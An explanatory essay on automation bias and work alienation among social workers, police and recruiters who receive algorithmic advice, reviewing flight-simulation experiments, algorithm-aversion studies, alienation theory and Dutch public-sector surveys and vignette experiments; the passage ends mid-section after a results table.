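# Automation bias and alienation among professionals who use algorithmic advice: evidence from social work, policing and hiring

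## What automation bias is and why it happens

Social workers, police officers and recruiters increasingly get advice from a computer when they make decisions about people. For example, a social worker who screens calls to a child protection hotline might hear from a teacher about a bruise on a seven-year-old. The screen shows a score of 4 out of 20, a statistical model's estimate of the danger to the child based on the agency's old records on the family. The social worker can also read those records before deciding whether to send an investigator. But reading them takes half an hour, reading the score takes a second, and other calls are waiting.

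Suppose the social worker relies on the model's score of 4 instead of spending the half hour reading the records. If the records contain a warning that the model gave too little weight, the social worker's decision will repeat the model's mistake. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, so that errors in the advice pass into the decision. They began to study it in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, and researchers have since applied the idea to medicine, public administration and hiring.

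### Forms of advice, kinds of error

Algorithmic advice is any score, ranking, recommendation or generated text that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. A risk score condenses a record into a number or colour band that shows how likely it is that, for example, a child will come to harm or a violent partner will attack again. Recruiters get a list of applicants ranked by predicted fit, and police officers who search a database with a photograph get a ranked list of similar faces. In the newest form, generated text, a language model summarises a case file or drafts a police report, and the professional edits and signs it.

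How a worker can check algorithmic advice depends on its form. A score can be compared with the file to see whether the two fit. Ranked lists are harder to check because the errors are mostly below the point where the reader stops. A recruiter who opens the top 20 of 300 applications never sees the evidence that number 140 was the best candidate. Summaries are harder still because the reader can't tell from the summary that a fact is missing. The only full check is to read the whole file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

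Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when an officer arrests the top match on a face-recognition list even though the man's alibi is already in the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The two are harder to tell apart when the system gives scores, because a low score, such as 4 out of 20, is both advice and the absence of a warning.

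People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means discounting algorithmic advice even where following it would improve decisions. Some people alternate between the two errors through selective adherence, following advice when it fits their prior view or a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. For example, an officer might accept a high risk score for a man from a distrusted neighbourhood but dismiss the same score for someone else. This officer will regularly produce overrides (decisions that depart from the advice) and may look independent in the statistics. Overrides are also how professionals use their discretion, the room to judge an individual case within the rules. We therefore can't tell from the number of overrides whether professionals are being vigilant or stubborn without examining the cases involved.

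### Better decisions and automation bias at once

In a hypothetical example, a worker decides 100 yes-or-no cases whose right answers become known later. The advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Without the advice, the worker decides 56 of the 80 correctly and 14 of the 20. With the advice on the screen, the worker decides 76 of the 80 correctly but only 5 of the 20.

| | Cases | Correct alone | Correct with advice | Decisions that match the advice |
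|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 80 | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| Advice wrong | 20 | 14 | 5 | 15 |
| All cases | 100 | 70 | 81 | 91 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, which would give an agency good reason to be pleased. Yet in the 20 cases where the advice was wrong, the worker now gets at least nine decisions wrong that they would have got right alone. These 20 are the cases for which the agency wanted a human decision-maker. A worker who took the full benefit of the good advice and also kept those 14 correct judgments would have reached 90%.

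The following rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice, is 91%. This overstates how much the worker defers to the advice, because a worker who never saw it would have matched it in 62 of the 100 cases anyway (56 in which both were right and 6 in which both were wrong). The nine overrides are also not very informative on their own. Five were correct and four were mistakes.

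Even the nine lost decisions do not prove automation bias. The worker may have read every file carefully and let the advice settle a close call, which is a proper use of advice. The term applies if the advice replaced checking, and to establish that, one has to know what the worker looked at, or at least that good contrary evidence was easy to find. The arithmetic does show that a high following rate, better average accuracy and automation bias can occur together, so better average accuracy does not rule out the bias.

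### Why people stop checking

For the social worker in the earlier example, the 4 out of 20 is the first thing on the desk that looks like an answer. Finding another answer means reading, comparing dates and perhaps ringing the school, and people tend to avoid that kind of effort when something easier seems good enough. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Linda Skitka, a psychologist whose experiments did much to establish the subject, describes the user's reasoning: why bother to scan and monitor, if the computer will always get it right? The advice has become a mental shortcut, and like most shortcuts it usually works.

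Workers then spend the time saved on other tasks, such as a court report due at four or a queue of phone calls. They have less attention left for the file, so even a worker who fully intends to look for warning signs looks less often and less closely. A busy worker would do this even without overestimating the model.

Faith in the computer matters more once the worker notices a conflict, such as a hospital visit in the records that seems inconsistent with a low score. People often believe computers analyze information better than they do, and Skitka likens the computer to an authority figure to whom users defer. Someone who thinks this way can dismiss the hospital visit by assuming that the model had the same records and must have taken it into account. Self-doubt can also make people defer to the computer. Aviation Today observes that a pilot who has not been following events closely may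 doubt their own understanding of the situation before they doubt the hardware.

Then there is responsibility. The rules may make the social worker solely answerable, but the decision can feel like one that two parties took, and people slacken when they share a task. Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, recounts an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Skitka's suggestion is that a computer can play the part of the other group members. (Whether it also weakens the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling one's actions, is a separate matter.)

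All four mechanisms would lead people to check less, so they are hard to tell apart by watching someone at work. But they would need different remedies. A lighter caseload, for example, would free attention but do little for a worker who thinks the model is cleverer than any human.

### The flight-simulation experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without one. Eighty undergraduates took part in a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving target, the task that needed the most constant attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their symbol passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each.

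Half of the students worked from the map and gauges alone. The other half also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. They programmed the aid to fail twelve times, giving no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events for which it gave no prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it 65% of the time (3.92 out of 6), although a map or gauge on the same screen contradicted it. Only one student in the aided group followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23% of the group followed all six.

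The aided group still did better overall. Skitka reports 88.67 correct responses out of 100 for them, against 83.68 for the unaided group. The published abstract states that participants without automation out-performed those with it, but that is true of the events that the aid failed to announce, not of the session as a whole. As in the invented example above, the total combines a gain and a smaller loss: the aid's users gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events that it handled properly, and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. Their errors on those twelve were of a kind that the unaided students almost never made.

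The students followed wrong prompts from the aid even though, on average, they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Blind faith is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. Still, the students who most believed that following the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds, and so did those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility. The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between off-loading and commission errors. This is only suggestive evidence for the shared-responsibility mechanism. The sample was just 39 people, and they answered the questionnaire after the session, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had just done.

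In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, even though both crew members had instructions to watch for events. Telling participants about automation bias beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not change omission errors. This difference makes sense if the two errors have partly different causes. People who have heard about the bias can distrust a prompt they see on the screen, but it is much harder for them to suspect that a prompt is missing.

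Pilots seem prone to automation bias too, even though they have more training and more at stake than students in a laboratory. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but did not apply it, so when professionals say in surveys how carefully they treat a computer's advice, their answers may not match what they do.

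### Complacency, and whether it is irrational

Engineers and accident investigators used a related term, complacency, for crews who failed to notice that an automatic system had gone wrong. Researchers use it to mean that people detect malfunctions less well when a system runs automatically than when they control it by hand. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap heavily and that attention is central to both.

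In their account, complacency appears mainly when a person is doing several tasks at once. The person attends to the manual tasks and neglects the automated one because it seems to need no attention, which is usually true. Each hour without a problem strengthens the person's belief that their attention is better spent elsewhere, so they check even less, a process that some psychologists call learned carelessness. When they discover a failure, their trust drops sharply and recovers slowly. Both experts and novices show this pattern, and neither practice nor simple training reliably removes it. Complacency decreases when the system's reliability visibly varies, presumably because the person then has a reason to keep checking.

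The same account covers commission errors. Some people never look at the contrary evidence because their attention is elsewhere; the social worker might leave a file unopened. Others look at the evidence without taking it in, as the social worker might when skimming the file while thinking about the next call. Others take it in but discount it in favour of the advice; the social worker might note a hospital visit and explain it away. An agency that logs only whether staff opened the file would detect only the first of these errors.

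Some of this behavior may not be a bias, since checking takes time and it can be sensible to check a system less when it is nearly always right. An air traffic controller or a caseworker who verified everything from scratch would get no benefit from the system. Skitka designed further studies to address this objection, telling people exactly how reliable each source was for every decision. In the flight simulation, one glance at a gauge that the student knew to be accurate would have exposed a wrong prompt, so a 65% error rate is hard to defend as a sensible way to save time, even though the students also had a joystick to operate. It is harder to judge what is sensible for professionals, because reading a family's full record takes much longer than a glance, the record is not 100% accurate, and nobody has told the worker how often the score is wrong. Some of what looks like bias in an office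 may be a reasonable response to a caseload, which would shift the blame from the worker to the workload but would not help a child whose file went unread.

### The practice that supervisors lose

Both accounts so far assume a person who could do the job well if they paid attention. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, challenged that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

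Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator changes the state of a plant with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skill fades without use, so after some years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often, and because they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who only monitor also know less about the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who steps in only when an alarm sounds has not done this, and must act on little information while the process is behaving abnormally.

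Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible for a deeper reason: if the organisation installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, a person who disagrees with it has no obvious basis for doing so.

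The vigilance result is weak evidence about risk scores, because a recruiter does not watch a steady dial for hours, and each case arrives with a file that anyone can read from the beginning. The argument about practice applies much better to office work. Social workers who learned to assess families before scores were introduced can compare a score with their own assessment. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A social worker who has always had a score on the screen when screening calls is in the position of that later generation. This is called deskilling, the loss of a professional's ability through lack of practice or redesign of the job.

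Three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians in a recent study detected about 6% fewer tumours when they worked without it. This is a single study of a visual task repeated in quick succession, and there is no comparable figure for child protection. But a decline within months is much faster than the generational decline Bainbridge feared.

Bainbridge's paper is as much about alienation, the estrangement of people from their work, as about error. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual. Monitoring was boring but carried great responsibility, and it gave workers no chance to acquire the skills that responsibility required. Workers who had lost their skills held on to high pay as the last sign of their status.

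### When people refuse good advice

People have also long made the opposite error of relying too little on algorithms, so making them more sceptical is not a complete solution. Statistical formulas have outperformed expert judgment in most comparisons since the 1950s, by about 10% on average in one review of 136 studies of health and behaviour, yet experts have often declined to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one cause of it.

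In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well the applicant later did. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Some saw a statistical model's 15 forecasts beside the results, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Four more studies varied the design, bringing the total to more than 2,300 participants.

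In every study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had watched it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who thinks little of choosing a bad route but may stop using a satellite navigation device that chooses one.

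Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimates about a picture and forecasts of how popular songs would be and whether two people would find each other attractive. The two results are mostly compatible, because Dietvorst's participants turned against a model whose errors they had seen. Logg and colleagues complain in a footnote that other researchers had cited that work as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was the participants' own estimate rather than a stranger's.

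Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and that this hurt their accuracy. This is evidence against treating over-reliance as the natural condition of professionals, and it contrasts with the case of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. But the pilots had an alarm, seconds to respond and a lot of other work to do, while the forecasters had time to weigh a number against their own opinion. A social worker on a hotline can face both kinds of situation in the same afternoon.

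In the Dietvorst studies, people became averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Professionals in these occupations also see such mistakes only some of the time. Laboratory participants who made admissions forecasts got the true answer within seconds, but recruiters never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, and a social worker who screens out a call may hear nothing more for years. Professionals do notice when a score looks absurd beside a file they know well. So they may come to distrust a system over its conspicuous mistakes and still rely on it where its mistakes are hardest to see. None of these experiments tested that combination, but it follows from them fairly directly.

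### Automation bias with current AI

The early experiments used simple alarms and regression formulas. Researchers have since found automation bias with modern AI in medical diagnosis and other assisted decisions, and evidence is accumulating that it also occurs with generative systems. The causes still seem to be shortcuts and a belief that the machine is superior. A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who labelled data with AI suggestions found evidence of both. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The strength and duration of the bias vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. More capable systems will not necessarily remove the bias, because people have less reason to check advice that is seldom wrong.

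Generated text can influence the judgement people use to check it, a problem that did not arise in the cockpit studies. The students in the flight simulation could always compare a prompt with a gauge that the aid could not alter. In an experiment on writing with a chatbot, the assistance shifted both the opinions in the finished text and the writers' own opinions towards those the model had suggested. A social worker who starts with a machine-written summary of a case may therefore base their view of the family on that summary, then use that view to check it.

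## What alienation from work means and how it is measured

The entry *Alienation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines alienation as a problematic separation between a self and something that properly belongs with it, which might be a person's work, colleagues or abilities. For example, a social worker who uses a risk score could make better decisions than before and still feel that the decisions are no longer their own. This is closer to alienation than to automation bias, because the decisions themselves may be sound.

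Philosophers call alienation subjective when people feel such a separation, and objective when it lies in how their work is organised, even if they don't feel it. A police officer who complains of merely feeding the computer is subjectively alienated. An officer who has no say over a risk score and no way to learn what it is for may be objectively alienated, even without complaints. Karl Marx wrote mainly about how work is organised, while most questionnaires measure feelings, so two researchers can study the same office and disagree about whether anyone there is alienated.

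### Marx's four forms of estrangement

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx described four ways in which wage labour estranges workers. He was writing about industrial workers, who made goods that someone else owned, so the idea has to be broadened somewhat to apply to a caseworker.

The first estrangement Marx describes is from the product. The factory worker's output belongs to the employer and adds to the capital that controls the worker's life. A caseworker's product is an assessment of a family, which belonged to the agency long before anyone introduced a score. But the score creates a situation close to the one Marx described. Developers build the model from records that caseworkers wrote over many years, and caseworkers then have to justify their decisions against a number derived from their own past work.

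In Marx's account, workers are also estranged from the activity of work itself. They work under compulsion, for a wage, and feel at home only when they are not working. A caseworker who starts with a score of 4 out of 20 instead of the file decides whether to accept an existing view of the family rather than forming her own. If the agency requires written reasons only for overrides, disagreeing with the score also becomes extra work. But a score could reduce estrangement if it settled the obvious cases and left more time for the difficult ones, which may be the part of the job that the caseworker values.

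Marx also described estrangement from human capacities. He thought that free, conscious activity distinguishes people from animals, because people can reflect on what they are doing and make things well even when no need compels them. He argued that wage labour turns this capacity into a means of staying alive. For a caseworker, the capacity at stake is judgment. Deskilling would damage it, but a caseworker could also keep the skill and have no chance to use it.

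Estrangement from other people follows from the other forms of alienation. Workers come to see others from the position they occupy at work, so a caseworker might think of a mother as a score of 17 before hearing her speak, or check the screen when they would once have asked a colleague. Marx also argued that the power workers experience as alien can only belong to other human beings. On this view, the caseworker can't blame the model, because managers bought it, developers chose what it would predict, and somebody decided what happens to staff who ignore it.

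On this account, the caseworker was probably alienated before the agency introduced the score, since salaried staff rarely control an agency's purposes. The score could only increase or reduce that alienation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Marx blamed the way employers used machines, not the machines themselves. This implies that two agencies could install the same score and alienate their staff to quite different degrees. Nobody has worked out how to measure such a difference in Marx's terms.

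### Turning the idea into something measurable

American sociologists of the 1950s and 1960s measured alienation by asking people about it. In *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of this research, Clavey counts 66 articles on alienation in the *American Sociological Review* between 1950 and 1960 and more than 275 in the following decade. Much of the later work relied on Seeman's *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959), which separated five meanings of the word. The right-hand column below applies these meanings to an imaginary recruiter who gets a ranked list of applicants.

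| Dimension | Meaning | What the recruiter might think |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | Expecting that one's own actions cannot bring about the results one wants | Whomever I argue for, the top ten get the interviews |
| Meaninglessness | Not understanding the events one takes part in | I have no idea what the ranking is looking for |
| Normlessness | Expecting that only disapproved means will work | To get a good applicant seen, I have to doctor the keywords |
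| Isolation | Not valuing what others around one value | They all care about filling posts quickly, and I don't |
| Self-estrangement | Working only for rewards outside the work | I do this for the salary |

Seeman's definitions concern what a person expects and understands, which researchers can ask about in a survey. But no theory connects the five definitions. A recruiter could feel powerless but understand the ranking perfectly, and researchers can pick whichever dimensions suit their study. Alienated work may also have narrower effects than its critics supposed. In *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, Seeman (1967) studied a random sample of working men in a Swedish community and found little support for the idea that unrewarding work leads to hostility between groups, political withdrawal or a general sense of powerlessness.

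The best-known attempt to connect these feelings with technology is Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), which compared printers, textile workers, car workers and operators in chemical and oil plants. It reanalysed a 1947 survey of job attitudes and added industry case studies. Alienation was lowest among the printers, who practised a craft, and highest on the car assembly line. Workers in an automated oil refinery were considerably less alienated than one might expect. Blauner concluded that mechanisation had increased alienation by fragmenting work. He also concluded that automation could reverse the trend by having workers supervise a whole process, which would restore their control, purpose, belonging and sense of self.

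Bainbridge later gave a much less cheerful account of the same sort of job, in which operators were bored and lacked the skills their responsibilities demanded. Blauner's evidence for the optimistic half was also thin. In *Alienation And Factory Workers* (1965), a review of the book, Hausknecht objected that much of the hope for automation rested on one case and that Blauner came close to equating alienation with low job satisfaction. Blauner had looked only at control over the immediate task and left aside who owned the plant, set its policy and controlled the terms of employment.

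Blauner found that textile workers who tended machines showed little self-estrangement, apparently because their traditional communities had never led them to expect control or self-expression at work. Printers did expect these things, so a technology that took away control would alienate them more. Experienced social workers, who trained for a job with wide discretion, resemble the printers. New recruits who have always worked with an algorithmic score may be more like the textile workers. Complaints about a score could therefore fade as staff turn over, even if the score and the rules for using it stayed the same.

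Sociologists in the Marxist tradition drew the opposite conclusion about automation. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that it divides work further and tightens managers' control. Knight (1980), in *Back to Work*, credits Braverman with bringing structure back into a field that had studied feelings and taken the workplace for granted, but complains that he barely examined how workers experienced these changes. An account of algorithmic advice could likewise fail by surveying workers' morale without examining the rules for overriding the advice, or by inferring morale from those rules alone.

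### Alienation from a policy: the Dutch midwives

People in public services may love their job but hate something the government makes them do. This problem is common there, but factory studies did not have to deal with it. An insurance doctor, for example, may enjoy the work but reject new rules that make disability benefits harder to get. Tummers, van Thiel and colleagues (2011), in *Policy alienation and work alienation*, call this policy alienation, which they define as psychological disconnection from a policy that a professional has to carry out while dealing directly with clients.

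Policy alienation has two dimensions, both borrowed from Seeman. Policy powerlessness is a lack of influence over a policy's content, its introduction in one's own organisation or its application to a particular client. Policy meaninglessness is the belief that the policy does no good, either for society or for one's own clients. For example, a social worker might have no say in whether the agency buys a risk score but complete freedom to disregard it for a particular family. The same social worker might think the score distributes investigators fairly across a city but find it useless for understanding a particular child.

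Researchers measure alienation with statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement about powerlessness at work is "My daily tasks are largely determined by others". A statement about meaninglessness at work concerns being unsure of the purpose of what one is doing. Statements about alienation from a policy name the policy, and one example concerns whether it contributes to the welfare of the respondent's clients. Answers within each scale tend to correlate, which suggests that the statements measure a single attitude. It is harder to show that this attitude is alienation and not, say, ordinary dislike.

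Of the 1,278 Dutch midwives invited to complete an online survey in May 2011, 790 did. The survey concerned a policy of routine ultrasound scans at about twenty weeks of pregnancy, not AI or algorithmic advice. The scan can find defects in time to treat them, but some midwives objected that it frightened parents unnecessarily or could lead to abortions. After a worrying scan, a hospital gynaecologist often took over the patient.

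*The effects of work alienation and policy alienation on behavior* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reports what each form of alienation predicted. Each number below is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in one dimension of alienation, holding constant the other dimensions and the midwife's age, sex, education and management role. Results in brackets were not statistically significant.

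| | Effort at work | Intention to leave | Willingness to implement the policy | Behaviour in support of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work powerlessness | −0.12 | 0.14 | (0.03) | (−0.02) |
| Work meaninglessness | −0.27 | 0.19 | (−0.03) | (0.00) |
| Policy powerlessness | (−0.05) | (0.00) | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Policy meaninglessness | −0.07 | (0.02) | −0.26 | −0.37 |

Midwives who felt alienated from their work put in less effort and were more inclined to leave, but they were no less willing to carry out the scan policy. Midwives who felt alienated from the policy supported it less but were not planning to quit. The two forms of alienation were almost unrelated, and the largest correlation between a work dimension and a policy dimension was 0.09. So an agency that asks staff only how they feel about their job could easily miss their alienation from its risk score.

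Meaninglessness predicted all four outcomes more strongly than powerlessness did. If the same holds for algorithmic advice, giving staff a vote on how to use a score would help less than convincing them that it benefits the people they serve. But this is only a hypothesis, because the survey covered one profession and one policy at one moment. It also can't establish cause and effect, since a midwife who resented the scan for some other reason might have called it useless and reported low support for it on the same questionnaire. The statistical models explained at most 19% of the variation in each outcome.

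On a ten-point scale, the midwives scored an average of 5.6 for policy powerlessness, well above their 3.5 for powerlessness at work. Yet they rated their support for the policy at 73 out of 100 on average, which the researchers labelled cooperation. People can evidently cooperate with a policy they feel they have little influence over. A high rate of following algorithmic scores is therefore no sign that professionals have accepted them as part of their work.

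### Vredenburgh's argument about opaque workplaces

Questionnaires can measure whether people feel alienated, but not whether they have good reason to. In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers such a reason. Vredenburgh begins with an imaginary society that an algorithm has made perfectly just. A reliable oracle has told the citizens that their society is just, but the algorithm is too complex for any of them to understand why. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong. If they are right, explanations are valuable for more than helping people detect errors or contest unfair decisions.

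The argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Work takes up so much of life that people inevitably adopt some stance towards their workplace, from identification to indifference or revolt.
2. It is part of being free to have a stance that fits what the workplace is really like.
3. To reach such a stance by more than luck or habit, people have to understand what the workplace does and whether that is good.
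4. They can't understand this unless explanations of it are available to them.
5. AI tends to make those explanations harder to get.
6. So AI tends to alienate workers, even where the workplace is a good one.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which Vredenburgh supports with the example of a false friend. Most people would rather learn that a friend is only using them than remain pleasantly deceived, because they could then change how they treat the friend. The third premise has practical importance, especially in professional work, because job descriptions never settle every case and people fill the gaps with their own understanding of what the job is for. A social worker who must decide whether a bruise and a missed school day amount to "reasonable concern" needs some idea of why the agency investigates families at all.

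Vredenburgh defends the fifth premise with two mechanisms, isolation and loss of control. The evidence for isolation comes mostly from online platforms. One worker in Hyderabad was paid to judge whether two photographs showed the same Uber driver, but she could not see the rest of the process. Platform workers also often have no manager to ask and few colleagues to discuss the work with. This evidence applies poorly to a social worker who reads whole files and works in an office with a supervisor.

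Loss of control applies better to professionals who use algorithmic advice. Developers need a measurable target, so a firm that wants good employees may end up with a model that predicts who will stay for five years. Once the whole firm uses the model, staying for five years can become what "good" means, much as standardised tests led schools to teach to the test. A recruiter who cares about other qualities then has to apply a definition of a good employee that they don't share.

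Vredenburgh borrows a distinction from the philosopher G. A. Cohen to describe two ways such a recruiter might react. Some people stop reflecting and act like automata, while others keep their own values, act against them and feel divided. The first reaction looks much like automation bias and may not hurt at all. The second involves no automation bias, because the recruiter has checked the ranking against the application and complies despite disagreeing with it. Felt alienation could therefore be strongest among the professionals least prone to automation bias.

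### Opacity before AI, and explanations that few people need

Vredenburgh accepts that bureaucracy was opaque long before anyone used AI. Large organisations have always divided up knowledge so that few employees see the whole, and people act on market prices every day without knowing what determines them. But she argues that AI makes the problem worse, partly because automated instructions can displace the managers who might have explained them. Workers can find and question a manager, even one who gives orders without explaining them.

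That reply is convincing for a driver who takes orders from an app, but weaker for a child protection office, where staff usually have a supervisor as well as the score. A published scoring formula might even be easier to examine than a senior colleague's hunches. Vredenburgh's argument can't show in advance whether AI has made a particular office more opaque, because that depends on what people there could find out before.

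A different objection is that few workers want or need to know how a model turns inputs into outputs. Vredenburgh agrees, and thinks the debate about opaque AI has focused too much on technical detail. If nobody should be in jail for lack of bail money, people can object to a bail-setting algorithm without knowing how it arrived at a particular sum. Sometimes people do need to know the general rules. When Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years. It helps to know that the system treated any paperwork error as a "failure to cooperate", which people can learn without reading code.

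A chart showing which variables raised a family's score would do little to reduce alienation in Vredenburgh's sense if the social worker still did not know what the score predicts or why the agency wants it. But professionals may need more detail than most workers, because a social worker who has to justify an investigation to a parent can hardly say only that the score serves a good purpose.

### Alienation that nobody feels

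Vredenburgh, following Hegel, calls the inability to understand one's institutions "subjective alienation". This is not a feeling, so a recruiter who could never find out what the ranking was for would count as alienated even if she were content. Many theorists accept that people can be alienated without being unhappy. Pappenheim (1959) wrote that people do not always notice their estrangement or find it disquieting, and Herbert Marcuse described whole societies whose members were alienated but happy. Capitani (2025), in *Perspectives of Alienation in the Digital Labour Market*, warns that treating alienation as private distress hides its collective and organisational causes.

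The objection to unfelt alienation is that it seems impossible to refute, because recruiters can be called alienated whether they complain or are content. To answer this objection, a theorist has to say beforehand what would count as an unalienated job. Marx relied on a view of human nature that many people now reject. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi proposes a less demanding standard, which is whether people can make their actions and roles their own. They fail to do this when, for instance, they feel powerless or indifferent to projects they used to care about. But much of this standard also depends on how people experience their lives, so it gives limited help in deciding whether contented recruiters are alienated.

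A more modest reply is to specify the structural conditions and check them separately from how staff feel. Researchers can ask whether staff can find out what the score predicts, whether they can override it without penalty, and whether anyone has ever changed the tool because they objected. If the answer to all three is no, staff have little control or understanding, whatever they say about it. The claim that the contented recruiter lacks both can then be checked like any other factual claim, although people can still disagree about whether to call this alienation.

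The kind of alienation in an office also matters because the remedies differ. Hegel thought that modern people felt estranged from institutions that in fact served them well, and that they needed to understand those institutions. Marx thought that the institutions themselves had to change. If social workers dislike a score that protects children, explaining it may be enough. If the score mainly saves money and leaves families worse off, explaining it better would give staff stronger reasons to dislike it.

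### Evidence for and against

The claim that algorithmic advice alienates professionals is about change, so testing it requires a comparison, ideally between similar offices with and without a score, or between the same staff before and after its introduction. Powerlessness and meaninglessness would have to rise more where a score was introduced than where staff only got more cases or paperwork. Survey questions about the score should be separate from those about the job, as they were for the ultrasound policy in the midwife survey. The claim would be stronger if staff could not say what the score was for, or if they followed it against their own judgment because overriding it would have caused them trouble.

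The claim would be weaker if staff had felt just as powerless before the score was introduced, or if the difference disappeared when researchers compared offices with equal caseloads. It would also be weaker if professionals could explain the score's purpose, overrode it freely and used the time they saved for work they cared about. Evidence that professionals were content would, alone, count only against felt alienation.

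Interviews and laboratory measures also bear on parts of the claim. Interviews, such as those in which Danish professionals discussed powerlessness and meaninglessness, can reveal reasons that a rating scale misses, but without a comparison they can't show that the technology is the cause. Laboratory measures of the sense of agency assess whether people feel they caused a particular result, which is much narrower than whether they can endorse their job.

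An experiment could also separate felt alienation from Vredenburgh's kind. Suppose an agency gave half its staff a full and honest account of why it bought the score. Those staff should understand their work better whatever the reason was. They should also feel less alienated if the score served families well, but more alienated if the agency had bought it mainly to cut costs. In the second case, a researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that the explanation had failed.

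## Experiments with civil servants and police officers

Most of the early evidence on automation bias came from studies of students and pilots. Since 2020, researchers have run experiments with civil servants, police officers and lawyers, usually by giving them a short written case, called a vignette, and changing one detail at random. For example, everyone sees the same score, but half are told that it comes from an algorithm and half that it comes from human experts. Any reliable difference between the groups must then come from what they believed about the source.

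### A score that contradicts the file

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments of this kind from the Netherlands. Participants played members of a secondary school's board and had to choose which of three teachers, all hired for a trial period, to let go. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate. Half were told that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it, and half that consultants had.

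The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. One teacher scored 4 and the others 6 and 8, but the worst written evaluation always went to one of the two with higher scores. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was therefore following the score rather than the written evaluation. The researchers based this design on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite her good record.

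The first experiment, in February 2020, had 605 Dutch citizens, and the second, a month later, had 904. Testing citizens makes some sense because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third experiment, in February 2021, had 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities and other public bodies. The table gives the share of each group who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

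| | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, first experiment | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, second experiment | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

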